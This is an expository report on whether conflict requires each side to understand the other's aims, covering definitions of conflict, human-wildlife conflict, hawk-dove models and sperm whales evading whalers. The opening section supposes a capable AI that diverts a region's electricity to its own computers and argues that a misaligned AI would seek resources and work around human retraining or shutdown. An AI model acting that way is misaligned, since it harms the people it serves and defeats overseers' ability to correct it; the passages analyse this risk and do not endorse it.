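# Does conflict between humans and a more capable AI require that each understand the other's aims?

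## What counts as a conflict, and what it means to understand an opponent's aims

Conflict research examines how people, groups and states come to oppose one another, and how they settle their conflicts or fail to. It has mostly dealt with human parties, who can usually guess at each other's interests. Artificial intelligence (AI) may produce a different kind of case, which raises the question of whether people and a far more capable AI could be adversaries if neither could say what the other wanted.

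Suppose an AI more capable than humans manages a region's electricity supply, and each month it directs more power to a cluster of computers and less to the towns, until the towns go dark. The engineers can see where the power goes but cannot work out what the computation is for. The system forecasts demand accurately, but nothing in it represents what people use electricity for. Whether the engineers face an adversary or only a large fault depends partly on facts about the system and partly on what "conflict" means, and researchers disagree about the definition.

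### Rival definitions

The economist Kenneth Boulding made awareness part of the definition of conflict. Under his 1962 definition, as reproduced in the quotation collection Quotewise, competition is conflict when the parties are "aware of the incompatibility of potential future positions" and each wants a position incompatible with the other's wishes. On this view, two parties who compete without knowing it are not in conflict.

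The psychologist Morton Deutsch defined conflict without requiring awareness. *Organisational Conflict and Its Management*, which tabulates definitions from the literature, credits him (1973) with defining conflict through incompatible activities, and *Conflict Resolution* states the idea: "A conflict exists whenever incompatible activities occur." An action is incompatible with another if it blocks or damages the other or makes it less likely to succeed, whether or not anyone notices. Both actions may even be the same person's, which puts her in conflict with herself. The article does mention perception, but as a mark of *potential* conflict.

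In a third group of definitions, one party's experience is enough for a conflict. Friedrich Glasl (2024), in *Konfliktmanagement*, a German handbook for managers and mediators, defines a social conflict as an interaction in which "wenigstens ein Aktor" (at least one actor) experiences an incompatibility with another actor as an impairment, meaning that the other is getting in the way of what the first thinks, feels or wants. Glasl's definition applies whether or not the other party does this knowingly, and whether or not the first party is right to blame it.

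Glasl reaches this position by disagreeing with Bruno Rüttinger, whose 1980 definition he admires for its sharpness. Rüttinger's last condition is that the parties be aware of their opposition. Glasl objects from experience that often only one side sees the situation as hostile, and escalation and the other familiar mechanisms of conflict set in anyway. In a similar definition from 1976, which Glasl quotes, Ken Thomas says that conflict begins "when one party perceives that the other has frustrated" one of its concerns, or is about to. *A Definition of Conflict*, a passage from the textbook *Organizational Behavior*, says it is generally agreed that there is no conflict if nobody is aware of one. That overstates the agreement, since Deutsch's definition contains no such condition.

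Glasl illustrates why experience matters with a dense crowd in which people knock elbows. Each has obstructed the other, so on Deutsch's definition the collision should count as a conflict. Glasl classes it as an incident (*Inzident*). An apology is enough to clear it up, because it explains that no intention or ill feeling lay behind the blow. But the explanation has to be believable. In FernUniversität in Hagen's *Konflikte und ihre Bearbeitung*, a text on handling conflict, a man in a bar takes a hard kick on the shin from a drunken friend and accepts the apology at once. The same kick from the stranger on his other side, who is wearing the scarf of a football club the man dislikes, would probably have started a row. The reactions differ because the man supposes different things about the person who kicked him.

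A small case brings out how the definitions diverge. Two households in a block of flats run their wireless routers on the same channel, so that each slows the other's connection. Applied to four versions of this story, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Situation | Boulding | Glasl | Deutsch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither household knows why its connection is slow | No | No | Yes |
| One household finds the cause and boosts its signal in response; the other suspects nothing | No | Yes | Yes |
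| The routers do not interfere at all, but one household blames the other and boosts its signal | No | Yes | Only if the boosted signal does harm |
| Both know the cause, and each insists on keeping the channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

As the third row shows, a mistaken grievance can be a conflict under Glasl's definition before any activity has obstructed another, so his definition is not simply a stricter version of Deutsch's.

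Other theorists have tried to accommodate both ideas. Ralf Dahrendorf (1961) counted objective opposition as latent conflict and subjective opposition as manifest conflict, a scheme that Glasl finds too broad and indefinite. Galtung, in *Theories Of Conflict*, distinguishes actor conflicts, over values, from structural conflicts, over interests. *Was ist ein sozialer Konflikt?* criticises existing definitions as regularly too narrow or too wide, sometimes both at once, and raises the possibility that the concept cannot be defined. Part of the difficulty is that definitions tend to follow their authors' theories, as Bartos and Wehr point out in *Understanding Conflict*. A psychologist might look to the adversaries' inner states, and a sociologist to observable behaviour. The choice often makes little practical difference with human parties, because they can report their inner states, but it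 makes a large difference with an AI, because its conduct is much easier to establish than its inner states.

### The engineering definition

Engineers have meanwhile given "human-AI conflict" a technical meaning of its own. Wen (2023), in *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, defines it as "the difference in the observation, interpretation, or action of one or more variables" between a human operator and an AI. The term AI covers a great deal here, since any control system with a sensor, a controller and an actuator qualifies. For observations, Wen measures the conflict by subtraction:

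$$\mathrm{VOD}(t) = x_A(t) - x_H(t)$$

VOD stands for "variable of observation difference", $x_A$ is the machine's reading at time $t$ and $x_H$ is the operator's. Wen treats each reading as the normal value plus errors. The normal value drops out in the subtraction, which leaves

$$\mathrm{VOD}(t) = f_S(t) + f_C(t) - f_H(t) - f_I(t)$$

where $f_S$ is the error due to a sensor fault, $f_C$ to a cyberattack, $f_H$ to human error and $f_I$ to sabotage. Say a tank stands at 80 degrees, the operator reads it correctly, and a faulty sensor adds 15. The difference is 15, the controller starts to cool the tank, and the operator tries to stop it. A difference in observation has become a difference in action, which is the usual sequence in Wen's account. The crashes of the Boeing 737 Max followed the same course: a sensor fault activated an automatic system that pushed the aircraft into a dive and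 prevented the pilot from pulling up by hand.

No term in these equations stands for an aim. The controller and the operator may have the same goal of holding the tank at exactly 80 degrees. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict differently, as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. It calls the failure miscoordination when the agents have the same goal, so the struggle over the tank would be miscoordination.

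Wen also holds that full automation will not lead to human-AI conflict, because conflict arises only where people and machines work on the same process together. This is correct under Wen's definition, but it leaves the harm to the darkened towns in place. Their electricity system could run without a human operator, and so without conflict in Wen's sense, while it kept diverting their power.

### A narrow and a wide sense

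Two senses of the word come out of these definitions. In the narrow sense, a conflict is a clash in which each party knows its own aims, knows the other's, and knows that the two are incompatible. This is Boulding's condition made slightly stricter, since two parties could be aware that their positions exclude each other and still know little about what the other is after. In the wide sense, a conflict is a situation in which one party's pursuit of its ends hinders the other's, whether or not either knows it. This is close to Deutsch's condition, restricted to activities that serve some end. Glasl's definition matches neither, because it asks for awareness on one side only. (Conservation researchers, whose conflicts involve wild animals, have a definition of their own.)

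An aim, in both senses, is the outcome that a system's behaviour reliably tends towards. By this definition, a thermostat can have the aim of keeping a room at 20 degrees, whether or not it feels anything. A neutral definition like this keeps the question about AI from becoming a question about machine consciousness.

The narrow sense implies that an embezzler and an unsuspecting employer are not in conflict until an auditor discovers the theft, and that the embezzler can postpone the conflict by lying well. That is hard to accept. The wide sense counts this case as a conflict, but it also counts the elbows in the crowd, every queue and every traffic jam. Glasl warns that unless somebody has to experience an impairment, the whole of our existence on earth would be conflict by definition. In favour of the narrow sense, some of what people do in conflicts seems to presuppose it. For example,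 it is hard to threaten someone without any idea of what he would hate to lose.

### Degrees of understanding

Awareness also comes in degrees. At the lowest, neither side understands anything about the other, like the two households with slow connections before either suspects a cause outside its own flat.

Threat recognition means knowing that another party is dangerous and how it behaves, without knowing what it wants. A letter carrier may know that a certain dog bites, that it lunges when the gate opens, and that it is quieter in the afternoon, but not whether it is guarding the house, frightened, or playing. This knowledge is enough to keep her from being bitten on most days, but it is less useful when circumstances change. She cannot tell, for example, whether leaving the parcel outside the gate would calm the dog, because that depends on what the dog wants.

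To answer that, she would need a model of the dog's aims. A model of another party's aims is a representation, however rough, of what that party is trying to bring about, used to predict or influence what that party does. Often only one side has such a model. For example, a car dealer learns from small talk that a customer needs a car by Monday, and sets his price accordingly. The customer thinks he is being helpful and doesn't care which car she picks.

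In other cases, each side has a model of the other's aims but doesn't know that the other has one too. For example, two drivers may be circling a full car park. Each has noticed the other and worked out that the other wants the next free space, but believes he hasn't been noticed himself. Each can try to anticipate the other, but has no reason to disguise what he is doing.

That reason exists at a flea market, because each side knows that the other has a model of it. The buyer knows that the seller is watching for signs of interest, so she picks up the lamp she wants and puts it down again with a shrug. The seller knows why buyers shrug, and mentions another customer who is coming back for it at noon. Bargaining theory studies this kind of haggling. Of the five situations, only this one clearly meets the narrow sense of conflict. The car park comes close, since each driver knows his own aim,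 the other's, and that only one of them can have the space, but neither knows that his opponent is also informed. It is not obvious whether the narrow sense should require that knowledge too, and Boulding's wording leaves the question open.

### Two kinds of gap

Calling one party "far ahead" of another can refer to either of two gaps. The capability gap is the difference in the parties' power to bring about the outcomes they pursue. The comprehension gap is the difference in how well each can understand the other.

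Two sides can differ greatly in capability but not in how well they understand each other, or the reverse. A supermarket chain that opens across the road from a corner shop can afford to sell milk at a loss for a year, and the shopkeeper cannot. Yet each understands what the other is trying to do. The car dealer and his customer are about equally powerful, since either can walk away from the sale, and the dealer's only advantage is that he understands her aims while she doesn't understand his. The less powerful side can also be the one that understands more. Servants in a large house often knew their employers' wishes and weaknesses far better than the employers knew theirs, but had far less power to act on what they knew.

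Because the comprehension gap is a difference, it is also zero when neither party understands the other's aims. This is roughly the case for the engineers and the electricity system, which have no model of each other's aims despite a wide capability gap. An AI confined to a chat window might be in the opposite situation, with a good working model of its users, who have no comparable model of it, but almost no power to affect anything. Predictions about a "superior" AI are easy to misread unless it is clear which of these situations they refer to.

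### Two claims about AI

People and AI could come into conflict even if the AI isn't hostile. An AI is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Whatever its aims are, it can usually serve them better by staying in operation and having more computing power, energy and money, so systems with very different aims may all tend to acquire the same resources. People need many of those resources too, and may want to switch the system off. Hammond and colleagues note that even aligned AI agents can come into conflict if they serve people whose interests diverge.

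People disagree about whether a clash between humans and a vastly more capable AI would count as a conflict. One view is that humans would not be the AI's opponents. An opponent is someone whose possible moves one has to take into account, and on this view the AI would have no more need to consider our moves than people have to consider those of ants. It might do us any amount of harm, but there would be no contest, because nothing we believed, offered or refused would affect the outcome. This argument depends only on the gap in capability, since the AI might understand people in every detail and still have no use for that knowledge.

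The contrary claim is that the AI would be our adversary whenever our choices stood in its way. People own the buildings that house the computers, decide who gets electricity, and can retrain a system or shut it down. If any of these choices affects whether the AI can achieve its aims, the AI has a reason to prevent that choice or work around it, even if it has no idea why people would make it.

Some of this dispute is about words. Someone who holds the first claim can grant that the AI's activities would hinder ours, which is enough for conflict in the wide sense. Someone who holds the second can grant that neither party might understand the other, which rules out conflict in the narrow sense. But the two sides also disagree about a factual question, whether human choices would still affect what an AI could bring about once the capability gap was very large. If human choices did still have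 an effect, a further question is how well the AI could deal with them by recognizing threats alone, without a model of what people want.

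## Magpies and elephants: can an animal be a party to a conflict?

The argument that both parties to a conflict must be aware of it appears most explicitly in conservation research, where one party is usually an animal. When elephants eat a farmer's maize or wolves kill his sheep, conservationists commonly call this "human-wildlife conflict". Critics of the phrase object that an elephant cannot be in conflict with a farmer, because it does not know what the farmer wants.

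### An awareness test

Peterson, Birckhead and colleagues (2010) say in *Rearticulating the myth of human–wildlife conflict* that to be a party to a conflict, an animal would have to be aware of its own goals and of human goals, and purposefully try to undermine people's ability to reach theirs. They think few wild species, if any, could meet this condition. It is slightly stricter than the narrow sense of conflict because it adds a hostile purpose. Two firms that bid for the same plot of land know that their aims are incompatible, but each may want only the land and have no wish to undermine the other.

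The condition is also stricter than the definitions that Peterson and colleagues cite in its support. One describes conflict as disagreement "among people", which excludes animals regardless of what they know. Another requires only that interests clash and that at least one party try to assert its own at the other's expense. An animal might meet this definition without knowing anything about human goals.

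To find out how researchers use the phrase, Peterson and colleagues searched three databases in November 2008 and kept 306 publications, from 1983 onwards, that spoke of human-wildlife conflict or of a particular version such as human-bear conflict. They added 117 abstracts of conference talks from 2004 to 2008. Two of them read the titles and abstracts word by word and sorted them by what the phrase meant. A student then repeated the sorting as a check, and agreed with them closely (a kappa of 0.94 for the publications and 0.89 for the talks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Grouped together, their counts come to this:

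| What the phrase referred to | Publications | Conference abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to crops, livestock or fisheries | 169 | 57 |
| Danger to people | 42 | 22 |
| Damage to buildings, vehicles, gardens and other property | 46 | 24 |
| Disputes between people | 11 | 1 |
| Conflict between people and animals that met the definition | 1 | 0 |
| Several meanings (reviews) | 37 | 12 |

Peterson and colleagues report that over 95% of the uses meant animal damage and under 4% meant disputes between people. The first figure holds only if one leaves out the 49 reviews. With the reviews included, animal damage accounts for 360 of the 422 items in the table, or 85%. (The table has one conference abstract fewer than the 117 they collected.)

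Only one item met the definition, largely because the definition requires an animal to knowingly oppose human goals, and few animals do. In the wide sense, most of the 360 damage reports would count as conflicts, since an elephant that eats maize hinders the person who planted it. The count shows how far the field's usage had moved from the awareness test, but it does not establish which of the two should be revised.

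### What the magpies did

The one paper that passed, *Evidence of target specificity in attacks by Australian magpies on humans* (Warne and Jones, 2003), examined 48 aggressive magpies in Brisbane in September and October 1999. All the attackers were male, and 71% of them attacked only one type of intruder. About half attacked only pedestrians, 10% only mail deliverers and 8% only cyclists. The magpies attacked every cyclist and mail deliverer who intruded, though this presumably covers only the birds that attacked those groups at all. They let some pedestrians pass, so they may have been telling individual pedestrians apart.

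Peterson and colleagues accepted this as a real conflict because the magpies repeatedly attacked specific people whom they saw as threats, and the people retaliated. That test is much easier to meet than the one they had set. A cyclist who passes under the nest tree is on her way to work and has no interest in the chicks. The magpie may mistake her for a nest robber, or it may merely react to something large and fast, with no view of her aim. Their aims are compatible, since she could get to work and the chicks could still fledge, and they conflict only because the magpie attacks.

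Other work on the same birds fits this reading. Cilento and Jones (1999), in *Aggression by Australian Magpies Gymnorhina tibicen Toward Human Intruders*, compared rural and suburban magpies around Brisbane during the 1994–95 breeding season. In 97.5% of cases only males attacked people, although females were at least as ready as males to attack other animals, so magpies distinguish between kinds of intruder. The rural birds did not react to people at all. In *Attacks on humans by Australian Magpies (Cracticus tibicen)*, Warne, Jones and Astheimer considered territorial defence, brood defence and testosterone as possible causes of the attacks. Any of these could drive a bird to attack even if it had no model of what people are trying to do.

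Evidence for such a model would have to separate a person's purpose from his appearance. It would be evidence, for example, if a magpie attacked a man looking for a way up the nest tree but ignored the same man, in the same clothes, when he was looking for a lost ball under it. To attack mail deliverers but not cyclists, the bird only has to tell the two apart and treat mail deliverers as dangerous, which is threat recognition.

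### What the elephants do

Unlike the magpie, which attacks a person, an elephant in a maize field comes for the maize, and would eat it just as readily if the farmer had moved away. In a 2025 commentary for the environmental news site Mongabay, the primatologist Tracie McKinney describes crops as a patch of high-calorie, easily digestible food, and calls the animals that feed there accidental actors in a conflict. She would therefore replace "crop-raiding", which makes them sound like thieves, with "crop-foraging".

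The two animals fall short of the narrow sense of conflict for different reasons. The magpie treats people as enemies, although their aims need not clash with its own. The elephant's aim does clash with the farmer's, because they want the same maize, but it may take no notice of him.

Elephants may know more about people than this suggests. *Animal agency in wildlife conservation and management* (Edelblutte, Krithivasan and Hayek, 2022) collects studies of animals that adapt to what people do and influence it in turn. A summary of the paper from Boston University mentions elephants that communicate about the best ways to raid crops. In its 2020 briefing *What is human-wildlife conflict?*, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) allows that wildlife may in rare cases be a party to a conflict, and gives the example of elephants that attack people in retaliation for past confrontations.

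Paudel (2026), in *Human-wildlife conflict or human-human conflict?*, denies that animals act out of hostility or revenge. The column appeared after an elephant in Chitwan, Nepal, smashed a house on 5 July 2026 and killed a mother and her four-year-old son. The same elephant has killed around 25 people over 16 years. Those deaths don't show whether Paudel is right, since an elephant might kill repeatedly out of revenge, out of fear, or because it keeps looking for food where people live. But even a vengeful elephant would not pass the awareness test, because it could remember that people had hurt it, and attack them for it, without any idea why they had done so. Animals that learn to evade their hunters may also have no idea why they are hunted.

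### Disputes between people

Some critics conclude that the farmer's real opponent is another person. In *Tilting at wildlife*, Redpath, Bhatia and Young (2014) examined the objectives on each side in 100 case studies of human-wildlife conflict published since 2010. In 97, they found a clash between conservation and some other human activity or interest. The other side was people's livelihoods in 65 cases and their health or safety in 15. Recreation, development, animal welfare and human well-being made up the rest. They cite what the literature calls "orang-utan–palm oil conflict". Oil palms can harm orang-utans, but the conflict is between people who want to protect the apes and people who want to plant the palms.

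Disputes between people account for under 4% of the literature in one review and 97% in the other because Peterson and colleagues recorded what each author used the phrase for, while Redpath and colleagues recorded which objectives lay behind each case. Redpath and colleagues used only categories of human objectives, so an elephant could not have appeared as a party. They also say their search was not systematic. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that animals are never parties to a conflict.

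Disputes that continue after the damage has fallen are better evidence that people are in conflict with each other. In the United Kingdom, hen harriers reduce the numbers of red grouse, which some people want to shoot. Researchers found that they could greatly reduce this impact by giving the harriers other food. Grouse managers have not adopted the method, and their conflict with the harriers' defenders continues. Hill (2021), in *Conflict Is Integral to Human-Wildlife Coexistence*, describes a similar situation in Norway, where the small wolf population lives mainly in areas with little or no livestock. Some rural people there, including hunters, still strongly resist the wolves. The wolf has come to symbolize rural decline, and reducing its attacks on livestock has done little to change that.

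A farmer in Chitwan made the point more simply when she came to claim compensation for crops a rhinoceros had damaged. Paudel asked why she was claiming when her parents never had. She answered that the government pays, and that "those are the government's rhinos."

These cases show that a dispute between people can outlast the damage that caused it. But a farmer in a valley with no conservationists would still lose maize to elephants, and might still shoot one. If nobody objected, there would be no second human party, but the farmer and the elephant would still hinder each other just as much.

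IUCN's current definition combines the two kinds of trouble. Its *Human-wildlife conflict* (2022) defines such conflicts as struggles that arise when wildlife poses a direct and recurring threat, actual or perceived, to people's interests or needs, and the threat leads to disagreements between groups of people and to harm to people, wildlife or both. IUCN says it adopted this definition because the older usage implied deliberate action by wildlife and ignored the disagreements between people. Read literally, the definition excludes the farmer in the lonely valley, who has nobody to disagree with. The 2020 briefing is less strict and describes social conflict as "almost always" present.

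### Whether the word does harm

The critics' practical argument against the phrase "human-wildlife conflict" is that it encourages people to blame animals. Peterson and colleagues reason that it makes sense for people who accept wildlife as combatants to turn their anger on the animals instead of on their human adversaries. In the United States, angry citizens hung spotted owls and Key deer in effigy. Neither species does people much harm. They hindered development only because the Endangered Species Act protected them, and people had demanded that protection. Redpath and colleagues add that anyone who sees a conflict with animals will look for a technical remedy, such as a fence or a chilli deterrent, when the people involved may need to negotiate.

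There is less evidence for this argument than its popularity suggests. The effigies show that people blame animals for human decisions, but not that the phrase "human-wildlife conflict" led them to do it. Redpath and colleagues only hypothesize that the phrase affects people's perceptions. McKinney cites research on urban coyotes in which words like "invaders" and "foreign" encouraged negative opinions and made people more afraid for themselves and their pets. This is closer to the evidence the argument needs, though "invader" is far more loaded than "conflict".

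Defenders of the word have answered in different ways. Treves and Santiago-Ávila, in *Myths and assumptions about human-wildlife conflict and coexistence*, drop the condition of awareness. They count any encounter between wildlife and people or their property as conflict if it results in direct competition, and state that "intention is irrelevant". They leave out indirect harm, such as the transformation of an ecosystem by human land use, to keep the concept from covering nearly everything, which was also Glasl's worry about wide definitions. They agree with the critics that "conflict with wildlife" portrays the animals negatively, but think that writers who speak only of coexistence aren't neutral either. Hill sees conflict as a normal part of living with wildlife and a useful sign that something has to change. IUCN warned in 2020 that calling a mild situation a conflict can escalate it,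 but that avoiding the word may leave communities feeling ignored.

The term "coexistence" also drew criticism in 2025 and 2026. McKinney recommended it, along with "interactions", in her August 2025 commentary. That same year, *Broadening the spectrum of conflict and coexistence*, a study of people and wolves in British Columbia, warned of a "coexistence bias" that leaves out the difficulties people face in sharing space with wildlife. IUCN published a definition of coexistence in March 2026. In its notes to the definition, in *What is Human-Wildlife Coexistence?*, IUCN stated that coexistence is not the absence of conflict, and recognised that wild animals are sentient, have agency and can change their behaviour in relation to people.

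Using the word "coexistence" has not always improved relations. *Exploring Human‐Wildlife Coexistence Through the Lens of Value Pluralism Among Indigenous Peoples* (2026) reports that people in Sagalla, Kenya, who have little say in how elephants are managed, saw coexistence as coercion, resisted it, and killed elephants in retaliation. They presumably resented the policy more than its name. Some people who bear the losses also object to the term "human-wildlife conflict." Mongabay's *Living with wildlife bearing the cost* (2026) quotes one who wanted to stop talking about it because "we pay a heavy price for sharing space with wildlife." This speaker was concerned with what people suffer, not with whether the phrase is fair to the animals.

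### Conflict without minds

Evolutionary biologists don't require the parties to a conflict to be aware of each other. They speak of conflict between parasites and their hosts, between siblings, and even between the genes in a single genome, which have no awareness.

One of their standard models comes from work that John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973 to explain why animals that fight over food or mates often don't use their most dangerous weapons. They simulated contests between five strategies, including "Hawk" and "Mouse". A Hawk always fights dangerously, and stops only when it is seriously injured or its opponent retreats. A Mouse never fights dangerously, and retreats as soon as its opponent starts to. Wadhawan (2013) reproduces the average payoffs from 2,000 simulated contests of each type. Against a Mouse, a Hawk averaged 80 points and another Mouse 29, so a few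 Hawks among Mice would prosper. But against a Hawk, another Hawk averaged −19.5 and a Mouse 19.5, so a few Mice among Hawks would prosper too.

The hawk-dove game is a simpler version with two strategies. Two animals meet over a prize worth $V$, and serious injury costs $C$. Hawks fight until one of them is injured, and doves display but retreat if the other attacks. If the animals are equally strong, each hawk in a fight has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering the injury, which gives it an average of $(V-C)/2$. Two doves each get the prize half the time. With a prize of 20 and an injury cost of 60, the payoffs are:

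| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −20 | 20 |
| a dove | 0 | 10 |

The payoffs stand for gains and losses in offspring, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy. Let $p$ be the share of hawks in the population. If the animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

$$\text{hawk: } -20p + 20(1-p) = 20 - 40p$$

$$\text{dove: } 0 \cdot p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 10p$$

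Hawks and doves do equally well when the share of hawks, $p$, is $1/3$, which is $V/C$. This mixture is stable. If half the population were hawks, a hawk would average 0 and a dove 5, so the share of hawks would fall. If only a fifth were hawks, a hawk would average 12 and a dove 8, so the share would rise. At one third, both average about 6.7. They would all do better as doves, getting 10 each, but a population of doves could not last, because the first hawk to appear would get 20.

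No animal in this model has a view of what its opponent wants. Each follows an inherited rule, and natural selection favours the rules that do better. Their contest is still a conflict in the wide sense, because both animals behave in ways that tend to get them the prize and only one can have it.

The original simulation included something like deterrence. A "Retaliator" fights harmlessly unless its opponent turns dangerous, and then hits back. Against a Retaliator, a Hawk scored an average of −18.1 and another Retaliator scored 29, so Hawks could not spread in a population of Retaliators. But this happens because Hawks keep attacking and leave fewer offspring, not because any Hawk decides against attacking.

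Animals often adjust to their opponent. When two funnel-web spiders contest a web, they first vibrate it, which reveals the difference in their weight, and the lighter spider retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to the likely loser's back can make it win. Johnstone (2001), in *Eavesdropping and animal conflict*, extended the hawk-dove game to animals that watch others fight and adapt their behaviour towards the contestants. Such animals can learn who is dangerous without a model of anyone's aims.

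Conflicts of this kind can also run over many generations. In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Dawkins and Krebs describe how an adaptation in one lineage, such as faster foxes, changes the selection pressure on another, which may evolve a counter-adaptation, such as faster rabbits. If this goes back and forth, the result may be a runaway escalation, or arms race. In an arms race between states, people on each side watch the other and decide to build more weapons. Rabbits become faster without the species deciding anything, because the slow ones get eaten and the next generation descends from the rest.

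The two sides of such a race may be under unequal pressure, an idea known as the life-dinner principle. Dawkins and Krebs took their example from Aesop, in a passage quoted in Wiktionary's entry on the principle: the rabbit is faster because he "is running for his life while the fox is only running for his dinner". A fox that loses a chase can still raise cubs, but a rabbit that loses will have no more young. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on rabbits than on foxes, and a lineage under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection.

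The advantage can also go to the attacker. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, by McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, describes the opposing effects of the life-dinner principle and the rare-enemy principle. Under the rare-enemy principle, prey are under little pressure to adapt to an enemy that most of them never meet. Cuckoos, for example, lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Every cuckoo descends from cuckoos that fooled a host, but many host birds descend from parents that never had a cuckoo's egg in the nest. A host species can therefore go on losing to cuckoos for a long time, even though raising a cuckoo greatly harms the host.

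### Facts or a word

Much of the disagreement between the two disciplines disappears when we ask what each expects to happen in the maize field. Peterson and colleagues don't deny that elephants and farmers compete for food, and they mention "human-wildlife competition" as one available description. Treves and Santiago-Ávila call such direct competition conflict. Evolutionary biologists don't need to claim that the elephant understands farming. They can all agree about what the elephant eats, what the farmer loses, and how little the elephant needs to know about the farmer, so in this case they differ only over whether to use the word "conflict".

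The remaining factual disagreements do not depend on the definition. Whether elephants take revenge is for elephant researchers to determine, and experiments could test whether the phrase makes villagers more likely to kill wildlife.

Awareness does affect how a conflict can end. Redpath and colleagues want grouse managers and conservationists to build trust and negotiate, but nobody can negotiate with a harrier. The magpie complicates this, because it can change what people do without negotiating. A cyclist who has been swooped on twice may take another road until the chicks have left the nest. The magpie doesn't need to know where she was going or why she minds being pecked, because she can work out for herself what the attacks will do to her and how to avoid them. But it can't offer her safe passage in return for riding more slowly.

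## Sperm whales and whalers: resisting a hunter whose purpose is unknown

Australian magpies attack people who mean them no harm, but nineteenth-century whalers were trying to kill sperm whales for their oil, which people burned in lamps and used to grease machinery. The whales had no way to find out why the whalers hunted them, so the two could not be in conflict in the narrow sense, which requires each side to know the other's aims. Yet the whales seem to have become much harder to catch within a few years of the whalers' arrival.

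### What the logbooks record

The whalers searched from sailing ships, often for days or longer between groups of sperm whales. When they sighted a group, they rowed towards it in open boats and tried to "strike" a whale, which meant getting a hand-thrown harpoon into it. This took from tens of minutes to hours.

Some historians had suggested that the whalers' success dropped early on because whales learned from each other how to escape. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, tested the idea on digitised logbooks of American whalers in the North Pacific. They could date the start of whaling in each area with reasonable accuracy only in that ocean, because whaling elsewhere had begun earlier or had been largely the work of other nations. The logbooks cover 77,749 days of searching, counted separately for each ship, and the crews saw sperm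 whales on 2,405 of those days.

For each sighting, Whitehead and colleagues worked out how many years had passed since the first sighting within 1,000 km. They then calculated a strike rate for each time lag $T$:

$$y(T) = \frac{\text{whales struck at lag } T}{\text{ship-days with a sighting at lag } T}$$

For example, if ships saw whales on 50 days in a region's third year and struck 30 animals, the strike rate for that year would be 0.6. In the North Pacific, the rate fell by about 58% on a time scale of 2.4 years, then levelled off. That is less than a fifth of a sperm whale generation, too short for an evolutionary arms race.

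### Four explanations

The first whalers to reach a region may simply have been better at their work. In that case they should also have done better elsewhere. Outside the North Pacific, however, the ships that entered a region within its first four years processed 0.80 whales per sighting day, and those that came five to nine years after the first sighting processed 0.77. The difference is well within the margin of error. (Strike rates were not available for other oceans, so this comparison uses whales processed on board.)

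Another possibility is that the easiest whales to catch died first, such as the sick, the very young, or mothers who stayed to protect a calf. This explanation comes close to the data only if about 2% of the whales were certain to be struck when first sighted, while the rest had a 1.6% chance of being struck per sighting. Whitehead and colleagues consider such an extreme contrast unrealistic, and even assuming it, the predicted decline is too gradual.

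That leaves learning, and the question of whom the whales learned from. Female sperm whales and their young live in family units of about ten. On average two units travel together, usually for a week or two. If whales learned only from attacks on their own unit, the share of units with experience of whalers after $T$ years would be

$$Z(T) = 1 - e^{-365\,sT}$$

where $s$ is the daily rate at which whalers sighted any given group, estimated at 0.000313. After 2.4 years, this comes to 24% of units. But suppose that a group behaves like an experienced one as soon as any of its units has met whalers before. The exponent is then multiplied by the number of units in a group, about 2.07, and the share of groups that behave like experienced ones after 2.4 years rises to 43%.

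The three models that could be fitted to the strike rates compare as follows:

| Explanation | Risk of a strike, per whale and sighting | Adjusted R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable whales died first | 1.000 for the vulnerable, 0.016 for the rest | 0.28 | −9.95 |
| Whales learned within their own unit | 0.038 before experience, 0.016 after | 0.28 | −12.14 |
| Units also learned from each other | 0.044 before experience, 0.019 after | 0.40 | −16.71 |

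The adjusted R² is roughly the share of the variation in strike rates that a model explains. The AIC (Akaike information criterion) measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and a lower score is better. Statisticians usually treat a gap of four or more points as considerable evidence against the model with the higher score, so learning between units is clearly the best-supported explanation. It remained so when Whitehead and colleagues varied the group sizes, the sighting rate and the definition of a region.

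Still, the conclusion is an inference from harpoon counts. Whitehead and colleagues concede that a combination of the other explanations might also produce a steep fall. Even their preferred model seems too slow, since it predicts that after 2.4 years fewer than half the groups would include an experienced unit. They note that experience could have spread faster if groups tended to split after an attack and the survivors joined whales that had never met a whaler.

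The model also can't distinguish learning from following. The strike rate would fall in the same way if an experienced unit fled and its companions merely swam after it. This matters little for this report's question, because in either case some whales had come to treat the boats as dangerous and acted on it.

### Giving up an old defence

The whalers' writings are the main evidence of what the whales did differently. Whalers believed that the whales were warning each other, sometimes attacking, and fleeing, especially upwind. Fleeing upwind makes sense because a sailing ship cannot steer straight into the wind and rowing against it is slow. Whitehead and colleagues add that deep dives would also have worked.

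They think the most straightforward change would have been for sperm whales to stop using their defence against killer whales, their most serious predator before the whalers came. Sperm whales often respond to killer whales by gathering in slow groups at the surface and fighting back with their jaws and flukes. Against men with harpoons, this only made them easier to reach. To give it up, the whales had to distinguish whalers from killer whales and notice that the usual defence went badly, but they did not have to know that killer whales wanted food and whalers wanted oil.

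### How finely animals classify people

Nobody can test what those whales knew about whalers, but experiments with living animals show how much an animal can learn about dangerous people. For *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023) set up cameras with loudspeakers at 21 waterholes in and around Kruger National Park. When an animal triggered a camera, usually from about 10 metres away, it heard one of five recordings: people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling and growling, dogs barking, gunshots, or harmless birds.

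In 4,238 independent trials, animals were twice as likely to run from human voices as from lions, and they left the waterhole about 40% faster. Of the 19 species (one of them a pooled group of smaller carnivores), 18 ran more often or left sooner when they heard people, and the difference was statistically clear in nine species when each was tested separately. Human voices also frightened the animals more than barking or gunshots did. Zanette and colleagues suggest that animals recognise people as the real danger and the sounds of a hunt as lesser signs of it. The volume of the recordings may also have contributed, because all were played at 60 decibels, which is natural for someone talking nearby but may make a gunshot sound far away.

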